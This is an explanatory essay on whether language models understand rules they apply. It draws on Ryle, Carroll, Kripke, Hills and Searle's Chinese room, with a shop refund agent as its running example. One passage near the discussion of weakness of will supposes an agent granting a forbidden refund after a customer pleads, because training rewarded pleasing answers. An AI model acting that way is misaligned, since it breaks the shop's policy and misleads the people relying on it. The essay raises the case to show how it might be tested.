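# Does Using Stored Knowledge Show Understanding? The Debate over Whether Language Models Reason

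## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands?

A language model is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. These models can state many facts and rules correctly, and they can often use them. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether this shows understanding. Some hold that a system understands a rule if it applies the rule correctly across enough cases. Others hold that such a system may only say and do what a person who understands the rule would, without understanding it.

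People disagree partly about what language models can do and how they do it, and partly about what "understand" means. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests these models, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a model to understand something.

### How language models and agents work

A neural network consists of layers of connected units, and every connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does its task well. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the task that gives language models their name. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or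 parts of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce a longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the result. Many products pick tokens partly at random, weighted by these probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one. The same question can therefore get a different answer on a second try, so a tester learns little from one good answer.

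Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its central part is attention, a mechanism that updates the network's encoding of each token with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". It can also connect a word in a customer's message with a clause several pages earlier.

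Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a corpus of web pages, books, articles and code that often contains trillions of words. The resulting base model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on example requests with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces outputs that turn out to be correct (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Both stages alter the same weights, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core.

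A model's weights stay fixed after training, so in ordinary use it does not learn from its conversations. It can draw on knowledge only from its weights and its context. The weights hold a compressed, lossy record of the training data. The context is the text in front of the model, which includes instructions, documents, earlier messages and everything the model has written so far. Lin adds external memory, such as databases and user profiles, but a model can use these only after other software has copied part of them into the context. Knowledge of what software is, or of how to count days, comes from the weights, while a refund policy that a shop wrote last week has to be supplied in the context.

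Having a model write out intermediate steps can help because its output becomes part of its context. Researchers call such text a chain of thought, and a model trained to write a long one before answering is a reasoning model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for each clue. A reasoning model's chain of thought compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and the model answered with the coffee bean. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps actually produce the answer.

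A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The surrounding software treats some of the model's outputs as commands, such as database queries. It carries them out and adds the results to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces another command or a message to the user. As Lin points out, each step inside the model is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole can work as a controller that makes decisions.

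### A refund policy as an example

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has a refund policy in its context. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but not of opened software. This resembles tests that researchers run. In *τ-bench* (2024) and a later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), a model plays a retail agent under a written policy. It must establish who the customer is, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before it changes the database, it must list the details of the return and get an explicit yes. Under the policy in *τ²-Bench*, it should also deny any request that breaks the rules.

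Suppose a customer writes on 20 March about a photo-editing program that arrived on 3 March. A tester can ask the model to state the rule, which requires little more than copying from the context. The tester can also supply the facts of the order, including that the customer has opened the program, and ask for a judgement. The model then has to count 17 days, find that the deadline has not passed, classify a photo-editing program as software, and recognise that the exclusion overrides the deadline. Or the tester can leave out the facts and ask what to do next. It would be a mistake to grant or refuse the refund based only on the customer's message. The model should look up the order and ask whether anybody has opened the program, since a delivery record will not show that.

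An agent recites the rule when it states it correctly, and applies the rule when it judges the order or chooses the next step. It could recite the rule but fail to apply it correctly, for example by quoting the policy word for word and, two messages later, giving a refund for the opened program.

### Which system, and understanding of what?

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) draw on cognitive science, philosophy and computer science for a framework that treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T. "Does S understand T?" has no clear answer until someone specifies both. The target might be the shop's two-clause rule, refunds in general, or the customer. Success with the rule would be little evidence that the system understands the customer.

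The system needs to be defined with the same care. Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of subject. The first is language models as a class, and the second is a particular trained system with frozen weights. The third is an embedded system, which is a trained system that can also use tools or documents while it runs. The fourth is a distributed system, where the unit is the whole ensemble and no single part need have the understanding. These distinctions can greatly affect a score. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to a set of online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin points out that connecting the databases changed the system but not the predictor.

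People can be part of the system too. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than a control group of physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Workflow can therefore affect accuracy, and this point does not depend on the strength of GPT-4, which is now an old model.

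In the refund case, whether the model applies the rule depends on what its tools do. If the database returns a delivery date and the model compares it with the policy, the model applies the rule. But the shop's engineers may have written a function that takes an order's details and returns "not eligible". In that case, ordinary code applies the rule and the model only reports the result. The customer would see the same refusal either way, so anyone who took it as a sign that the model understands the rule could be crediting the model with what the code did.

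### Accounts of understanding

Chen and colleagues start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, which one can do more or less deeply. Accounts differ on what this involves. On an ability-based account, understanding something consists in being able to do certain things with it, which might include making predictions, solving problems, recognising new instances, or answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal representation, such as a "world model" that mirrors how things in the world relate to each other.

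On a purely model-based account, a system could count as understanding something because it has the right representation, even if it never uses it. But someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation does not obviously understand it, even if their brain turns out to encode the law. It is also hard to say which internal properties matter for understanding, and harder to measure them. On ability-based accounts, it is hard to infer a general ability from a finite number of successes. An agent that has handled 200 returns correctly might be able to apply only this refund policy, any policy with a 30-day limit, or any refund policy at all. One reason to look inside a system is that its workings may indicate how general its ability is.

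Either account can add further requirements, such as one about causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. They imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with a different person, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same state, but it has never met her. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since its internal state and abilities are the same in both cases.

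The other optional requirement is subjective experience, which seems to matter more for understanding love or grief than for understanding a returns deadline. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen seems to draw on both requirements. She told the Harvard Gazette that people assume someone who says it is raining knows about weather and has felt rain on their skin, and that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

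For the refund agent, the accounts direct attention to different things:

| Account or requirement | What would matter in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Ability-based | Correct decisions over many orders, including products and versions of the policy that are new to it |
| Model-based | An internal state that tracks the days since delivery and the condition of the software, and that drives the decision |
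| Causal history (optional) | A suitable link between the words and actual goods, parcels and customers, through training text, tool results or both |
| Subjective experience (optional) | Some felt grasp of the matter, for which no widely accepted measure exists |

Chen and colleagues allow that a system may understand a target in one sense but not in another, and they do not choose between the accounts.

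### Is good performance understanding, or only evidence of it?

Two imaginary programs show why the choice of account matters. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The program that Chen and colleagues call LOOK-UP contains a table of past observations. Their other program, EQUATION, computes the distance from Newton's laws:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres for 2 seconds and 44.1 metres for 3 seconds. Real objects fall a little less far because the air slows them. The formula leaves out this effect but the observations in the table include it, so on one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%.

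An imaginary Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode, also imaginary, treats the scores as indirect evidence of understanding and favours EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. They agree on every score, so running the same test again would not settle their disagreement.

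If both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds and the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres. People who hold an ability-based account can now prefer EQUATION too, since they don't have to equate ability with the score on one fixed test. They then agree with those who hold a model-based account, but for a different reason. They see the new answer as an exercise of the understanding itself, rather than as evidence of the formula inside. The disagreement would resurface if the table were so large that no question ever fell outside it. Such a table is close to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. John Searle's Chinese room raises a related worry about a person who answers messages in Chinese, a language he does not understand, by following a book of instructions.

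A correct answer to a single new case is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. If LOOK-UP averaged the two nearest entries in its table, then with the frictionless values it would answer 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds. That is about 4% too high, but a lenient test would mark it as correct. If the table ends at 5 seconds, averaging would not help with 10 seconds. Millière and Buckner describe a similar sceptical view of language models, that they succeed by interpolating between memorised examples and become unreliable where the training data offers little support. The 30-day limit in the refund example is therefore a rather poor test, because it is common and the training text probably contains many cases like it. A limit of 23 days would be a better test.

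### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a given test. Performance is evidence of competence, but further evidence can overturn conclusions drawn from it. Millière and Buckner stress that a system can do well on a test without having the competence being tested, or do badly despite having it.

A score can overstate a model's understanding if the test questions were in the training data, or if a superficial cue happens to go with the right answers. An agent that refuses every request containing the word "opened" will get all the cases of opened software right, but it will also refuse a customer who opened the outer parcel and left the program sealed. A score can also understate understanding when something unrelated to the capacity gets in the way. Under the *τ-bench* policy, the agent should not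 send a message and make a tool call at the same time. An agent could judge a return correctly but break this rule, which would be a real failure, though hardly a failure to understand refunds.

Someone already convinced that models do or don't understand can easily explain away any result to the contrary, by blaming a failure on the test's format or attributing a success to memorisation. Each explanation should therefore come with its own prediction. If the format caused the failure, the model should succeed once the tester corrects it. If the model relied on a cue, its performance should drop sharply once the tester removes that cue. Millière and Buckner recommend testing models on new items under controlled conditions and experimenting on the internal mechanisms that cause their answers.

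### "It only predicts the next word"

The philosophers Millière and Buckner reject a popular argument that would make all this testing unnecessary. It holds that language models cannot reason or understand because developers train them to predict the next token, and so predicting tokens is all they do. Millière and Buckner say the argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for functions beyond next-token prediction, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. They call the argument the redescription fallacy, a term they coined in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), where they apply it equally to the claim that a model merely does statistics or linear algebra.

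In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that post-training makes language models more than next-token predictors, using two household products as analogies. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to suit them. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever changed the base product for that purpose, so the philosophers still count it as a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. They also object that "next-token predictor" explains too little. A model trained on baseball and a model trained on baking both predict tokens, so that fact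 alone cannot explain why only one of them is good at answering questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s.

Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote on the opposing side, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what these models do. But he adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to the models, so he is not denying that they have this ability. The disagreement is largely about which description of the system to treat as basic.

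Rejecting the fallacy gives no positive reason to think that any model understands anything, and Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning at all. The training objective is also still relevant. Millière and Buckner accept that it and the training data plausibly limit what a model can learn, and that mathematical proofs set bounds on what a transformer can compute under given constraints. But we cannot determine from the fact that a particular agent was trained to predict tokens whether it counts the 17 days or merely reacts to the word "opened". That depends on what training has produced in its weights, and finding out requires testing the agent and examining its internal workings.

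## Why might applying a rule count as understanding it?

Philosophers were debating whether to judge people's understanding by what they do with their knowledge long before the question arose for language models. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them all, but still plays stupidly. He may not notice which maxim fits the position, or may notice and not see what move it calls for. Ryle concluded that no set of truths separates the good player from the bad one.

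Ryle held a similar view about plain facts. A person might be able to recite a table of road distances, including the distance from Oxford to Henley. But when told how far Henley is from the village of Nettlebed, which lies between them, this person cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thought we would say that this person no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. He contrasted the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession", and thought that a person effectively possesses a fact only if they can use it to solve other problems.

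### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking a view that he called the intellectualist legend. On this view, people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable proposition, such as a rule, and then carry it out. A cook would have to go through the recipe in her head before cooking. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, made the following objection:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires an earlier act of considering a suitable proposition, and that the person must perform this earlier act intelligently too.
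2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly.
3. The earlier act therefore requires a still earlier one, which requires another, without end.
4. Nobody could ever begin such a series, yet people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The regress arises both in choosing a rule and in applying it to a case, and both matter for a refund agent. Ryle asked why a hero about to rescue a drowning man thinks of a moral rule and not a cooking recipe. If he needs a further rule to tell him which rules are relevant, he also needs one to select that rule. Even after picking the right rule, a person must still see what it requires in the situation, because a rule is general and cannot mention every detail. At some point people must be able to apply a rule without consulting another rule about how to apply it.

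### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades, but in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, defenders of this view can block the regress with an observation by Carl Ginet. A person who turns the knob and pushes the door to leave a room uses her knowledge that this will open it, but she need not stop to consider that fact. If knowledge can guide action this way, no earlier act of considering is necessary and the regress never starts.

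Stanley and Williamson also objected that only intentional actions require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips isn't using that knowledge. This objection would make Ryle's argument hard to apply to language models, because people disagree about whether models do anything intentionally. Brian Weatherson's later version of the argument avoids this problem, because bringing the right maxim to mind can be intelligent or stupid even when it isn't intentional, and that is enough to restart the regress. Intellectualists can reply that a performance may be evidence of knowledge without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

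On Stanley and Williamson's account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. An obvious counterexample is an instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells you that you could swim like that. You believe her, but you still don't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore require a person to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the movements as something to do rather than something to watch. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not solve the swimming problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason in Stanley and Williamson's argument to take the proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion precise by comparing it to a computer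 program. On her proposal, a practical representation divides a task into steps so small that the system can already carry out each one, so anything that represents a task this way can perform it.

Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that the whole debate over knowing how and knowing that rests on a misreading of Ryle. He used the two phrases in a technical sense, to reject a particular picture of intelligence. She thinks replacing the act of considering a rule with an inner state of grasping it does not help, because one can still ask whether the person grasps or applies the rule properly.

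This dispute has a limited effect on how to test for understanding. Both sides agree that the chess player who can only recite the rules lacks something. On Pavese's version of intellectualism, anyone with the missing knowledge would also have the ability to play, so an intellectualist who follows her has as much reason as Ryle to watch him play. The sides disagree about what the ability consists of. Intellectualists expect to find a representation of how to perform the task, so they also have a reason to examine a model's internal workings.

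### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

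The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. Achilles thinks a premise is missing, and asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, and asks what happens if he still refuses Z. Achilles replies that logic would force him to accept it, and the Tortoise has him write that down as E. Months later they have reached step 1,001, with several million still to come.

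The Tortoise never rejects anything Achilles proposes, and everything in the notebook is true. But the Tortoise treats each principle of inference as one more statement to accept, and accepting a statement is different from drawing a conclusion. Ryle told the same story about a dull pupil and concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some facts to accepting others.

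Stanley answers that the pupil has not really understood the premises, because understanding an "if" sentence includes being disposed to infer from it. This may save the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but it makes a readiness to draw conclusions part of understanding the premises, which anyone who wants to test understanding by application could accept. Stanley's answer also depends on a theory of meaning that Williamson and others dispute.

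Suppose a shop's agent has two lines in its context, the rule that the shop does not refund opened software and the fact that this order is opened software. The agent grants the refund anyway. An engineer adds a third line: if an order is opened software and the rule excludes opened software, refuse the refund. However many lines the engineer adds, something must still use them to produce the refusal, just as a processor must run a program file before the program does anything. In an agent, that is either the computation the model performs with its weights or ordinary code outside the model.

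Applying the rule also requires skills that the rule does not contain. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, points out that to follow an instruction manual you need to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. An agent applying the refund rule likewise needs to know what counts as software and what counts as opened, because the rule does not define either.

Adding a line can still be useful. Carroll wrote the Tortoise to refuse to draw the conclusion, whereas an extra instruction changes a model's input and may well change its output. People who work from written policies also depend on unwritten skills. Carroll's puzzle shows only that having a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it, so an engineer who wants to know has to look at what the agent does with the rule.

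### Use, rules and "quus"

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom Chen and colleagues name as a forerunner of ability-based accounts, went further than Ryle by suggesting that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use in the language. Others extended this to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head.

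However, "use" covers many things. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) consider the instruction to perform a backflip and land in a split. A person might show that they understand it by writing consistently about acrobatics, pointing to someone doing it, drawing it, doing it, or even trying and failing. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it is a mistake to assume that these are all signs of one uniform thing called understanding. Similarly, an agent might explain a refund policy well to customers but be bad at spotting which orders it covers.

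Wittgenstein also worried about how a rule can determine what to do next. If people always had to interpret a rule before acting on it, they would need another rule for interpreting the interpretation. Like Ryle, he thought this chain must end in action. In a passage that Tanney quotes, the speaker has simply "been trained to react to this sign in a particular way". A language model that reacts reliably to the word "refund" fits this description. But Wittgenstein added that a person follows a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts, and that thinking you are following a rule is different from following it. It is harder to say whether the model takes part in a custom.

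Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a numerical puzzle in 1982. Imagine a person who has done many additions but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. Kripke then defines another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30. They agree on every sum she has ever done, but for 68 and 57 addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. A sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition all along when she said "plus". Her past answers can't settle this, since they fit both functions. If she says she was counting, the sceptic raises the same doubt about "count". Appealing to how she is disposed to answer doesn't help much, because she is also disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and no one thinks those mistakes are part of what she means by "plus".

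The same thing can happen with refunds. Suppose an agent's 200 correct decisions under the 30-day limit all concerned orders below £500. Its record fits both the shop's rule and a rule that allows 30 days for orders below £500 but 10 days for more expensive ones. A tester can distinguish the two rules with a £600 order returned after 20 days, but infinitely many other rules will still fit the agent's decisions after that test and any finite number of further tests.

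This first problem is one of evidence, and testers can make progress on it by testing for the likely alternatives. They have little reason to suspect a hidden £500 threshold, but plenty of reason to suspect that a model has learned 30 days as the usual answer. Kripke asked the deeper question of what fact could make it true that someone meant addition. On his reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about that person in isolation does so. According to this reading, we accept that she means addition because her answers agree with ours. Many philosophers reject this conclusion, and many doubt that it was Wittgenstein's. If it is right, it applies to people as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to deny understanding to language models alone. Examining a machine's mechanism would not answer Kripke's question, because a real machine is finite and sometimes breaks down, and we have to know which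 function it is supposed to compute before we can call an output a malfunction. But the examination could rule out particular alternatives, such as a stored table of answers.

### When 30 days becomes 14

Alison Hills's 2016 account of understanding why gives testers more definite signs to look for. Suppose q is the reason that p is true. Hills thinks that someone who understands why p is true has control of the relation between p and q. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation of why p is true and give it in their own words. Given q, they can conclude p, and given p, they can identify q as the reason. They can also do both in cases that are similar but not identical.

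Now let the shop cut its limit from 30 days to 14. A customer asks to return a photo-editing program 17 days after delivery. The right decision depends on the limit and on whether anyone has opened the program:

| Condition of the program | 30-day limit | 14-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Refund | No refund: three days late |
| Opened | No refund: opened software | No refund: opened software, and three days late |

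The sealed program tests whether the agent draws the new conclusion. An agent that has learned 30 days as the usual limit might quote the new policy correctly and still grant this refund. For the opened program, the decision stays the same, but the explanation should now include two sufficient reasons for refusing. An agent that gives only the old reason has the right answer but doesn't fully understand why it is right.

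James Woodward's account of explanation shows the same difference. As Chen and colleagues describe it, understanding a system means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward was concerned mainly with causes, but such questions also apply to a policy, because the policy makes the decision depend on certain facts. Suppose the agent has refused the opened program, and the customer asks whether she would have got her money back if she had left it sealed. The answer is yes under the old limit and no under the new one. A test that recorded only the refusal would not show whether the agent could answer her question correctly.

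A tester who changes the number can still give an agent too much credit. The correct treatment of an order that is 10 or 35 days old is the same under the old and new limits, so an agent that ignored the change would get both right. If the test contained one sealed order for every age from 1 to 60 days, this agent would be wrong only on the 16 orders aged 15 to 30 days. It would score 73% without using the new rule.

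Hills describes understanding mainly through what a person can do. Smith's *Explanation, understanding, and control* (2014) also requires a representation. Smith proposes that someone who understands why something is so must possess a successful explanation of it and be able to form rational intentions using that explanation across a range of conditions. Hills requires the explanation to be true but does not require the person to know it. If an engineer guessed the 14-day limit correctly, Hills could allow that an agent working from this guess understands why the shop refuses a refund. Cristóbal de Losada's *Understanding Requires Knowledge* argues against her that understanding requires knowledge, partly because of what it takes to act for a reason. The agent would make the same decisions whether the engineer guessed or knew the limit, so testing those decisions could not settle the disagreement.

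### Can a system apply a rule without understanding it?

Someone can clearly act in line with a rule by luck. Ryle describes a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck because most of his moves break the rules, he would not make this one again in the same position, and he could not explain the threat it countered. To judge whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill, they would look at his other shots, whether he allows for the wind, and the advice he gives his neighbour. So although Ryle is often read as reducing the mind to behaviour, he thought that a single piece of behaviour shows very little about whether someone understands.

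Reliable success is not enough either. Ryle says that we do not call a good clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, although the clock keeps time and the seal performs its tricks flawlessly. A modern example is a spreadsheet formula that applies a returns policy by comparing the days since delivery with a limit in another cell. If someone changes the limit from 30 to 14, every later decision will be right. The formula works for any number of days, and someone can type in a different date to see what the decision would be, but few people would say that it understands the policy.

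A defender of the applied test could say that the formula has a minimal understanding of a very narrow rule. A more natural reply is that the formula can do only one thing. It cannot tell software from a box of pencils, explain the refusal, notice that the delivery date is later than today's, or see that a customer who never received the parcel has a different problem. Ryle thought that skills show themselves in indefinitely many ways, and a language model can at least attempt most of these tasks. This reply works only if the model can actually handle that variety. An agent that succeeded with software and 30 days but failed with cosmetics and 21 days would be more like the formula than its fluent explanations suggest.

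One of Ryle's marks of intelligence fits language models less well. He held that people with a skill are still learning, so each performance affects the next, while each performance of a mere habit copies the last. A model may correct itself within a conversation, but its weights stay fixed, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless someone saves a note of the mistake and supplies it again.

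### Can a system understand a rule without applying it?

People often break rules they understand well. Ryle, a pipe smoker, admitted that he would fill and light his pipe while persuading himself to smoke less. He used the example against the intellectualists, since he had reasoned correctly and still not acted wisely. But it is also a problem for anyone who treats a failure to act as a failure to understand. The smoker lacks self-control, but he can still explain why he should stop, say what would happen if he did, and advise other people.

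Ryle also describes a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children back from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. We conclude that the skater doubts the ice because nearly everything he does counts against his words. We do not conclude that the smoker doubts the dangers of tobacco, because most of what he says and does about smoking, apart from the smoking itself, agrees with what he claims.

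A tester can look for the same pattern in an agent. Suppose the agent grants a refund for opened software after a customer pleads. It may be unable to apply the exclusion, or it may be able to, but training that rewarded pleasing answers had a stronger effect on its output. The tester could remove the pleading, or ask the agent to review another agent's decision in an identical case. If it still gets the answer wrong, there is no reason to invoke anything like weakness of will. If it gets these cases right and fails only under pressure, it has much of the ability that Hills describes, though it may still be a bad choice for handling refunds. Calling it weak-willed in the full sense would also assume that it wants something, which the test cannot establish.

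Another difficulty is that someone may understand an activity without being able to do it. A paralysed swimming coach cannot swim, but she can tell a pupil exactly why his kick is slowing him down. Stanley and Williamson give the similar example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a stunt that she cannot do herself. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. An ability-based account can allow for the coach if it counts judging, explaining and correcting among the relevant abilities. Similarly, an agent that has lost access to the shop's refund tool can't issue a refund, but it can still say who should get one.

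### Which applications carry the most weight?

Stating the rule correctly is the weakest evidence of understanding it. One correct decision on a familiar kind of order is only slightly better evidence, because an agent could make it by luck, like Ryle's drunkard, or by always using 30 days.

Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect are much stronger evidence of understanding. Cutting the limit to 14 days should change the decision on a sealed program that is 17 days old, but changing the customer's name should not. An agent that passes both tests is responding to the facts that matter under the policy, at least in these cases. The pairs should also cover unfamiliar goods and unusual limits.

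The amount of help the tester gives also matters. If a question quotes the relevant rule and lists the facts, the agent doesn't have to recognize which rule applies, which is the step Ryle thought a fool would get wrong. Finding the exclusion for opened software in a long policy without help is stronger evidence of understanding. So is correcting mistakes without a hint. An agent that notices that a colleague counted from the order date instead of the delivery date is using the rule as a standard, which the spreadsheet formula cannot do.

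## Does the Chinese room show that correct use is not enough?

A spreadsheet formula can apply a refund rule without a mistake, but it can do so little else that few people would say it understands the rule. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) described the Chinese room, where the answers are as varied and as good as a native speaker's, and argued that understanding is still missing.

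Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program of this kind can answer that he didn't, because it applies stored general information about restaurants to the new story rather than merely reciting it. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

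### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they give him a third, with more English rules for which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this.

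Suppose the rules become so good, and the man so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well. Searle thought it obvious that the man would understand the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero.

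The room could also run a shop's refund desk. The man would refuse a refund for an opened photo-editing program, grant one for a sealed program, and change his decisions when new symbols cut the time limit for refunds from 30 days to 14. He would fully understand the rules he follows about shapes, but he would have no idea that the symbols concern software, customers or money.

### The argument in premises

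Searle later restated his reasoning more formally, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". His 1990 version goes roughly like this:

1. Programs are syntactic. They operate on symbols according to their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
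4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room is supposed to establish the third premise, since the man has all the syntax but doesn't know what the symbols mean. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by their causal roles, reject this premise and say that symbol processing with the right organisation does have meaning. The first premise can also be challenged, because a program is purely formal on paper but becomes a physical process with causes and effects when it runs. David Chalmers made this point in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with a parody: recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot suffice for a cake. A defender of Searle could answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour and butter, just as Searle thinks the mind comes from the brain's biology.

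If the Chinese room argument works, a program can apply knowledge correctly in any number of cases without understanding it. An agent could decide every possible refund case correctly and understand nothing about refunds. The argument would therefore refute any ability-based account that treats such decisions as sufficient for understanding, whatever produces them.

Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it does not prove that machines cannot understand. Searle said that people are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the right physical properties could think too. The argument also sets no limit on what programs can do, because Searle stipulates that the room performs perfectly. A language model's results on a reasoning test are therefore not evidence for or against his argument.

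### Could the whole system understand?

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. But they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand it.

Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do every calculation in his head. The man can then work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

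Critics reply that the memorised program may be a second system inside the man. Marvin Minsky compared such a system to a virtual machine, which exists only while certain software runs on a computer. David Cole pointed out that one computer could run a Chinese-speaking program and a Korean-speaking program at the same time, so neither speaker would be identical to the computer. The man says no if you ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, but if you ask him in Chinese, he will presumably write symbols that mean yes, because his answers match a native speaker's.

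Searle had anticipated this reply. He wrote that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He accused his critics of assuming what they needed to prove. He also thought they would have to say that his stomach understands, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

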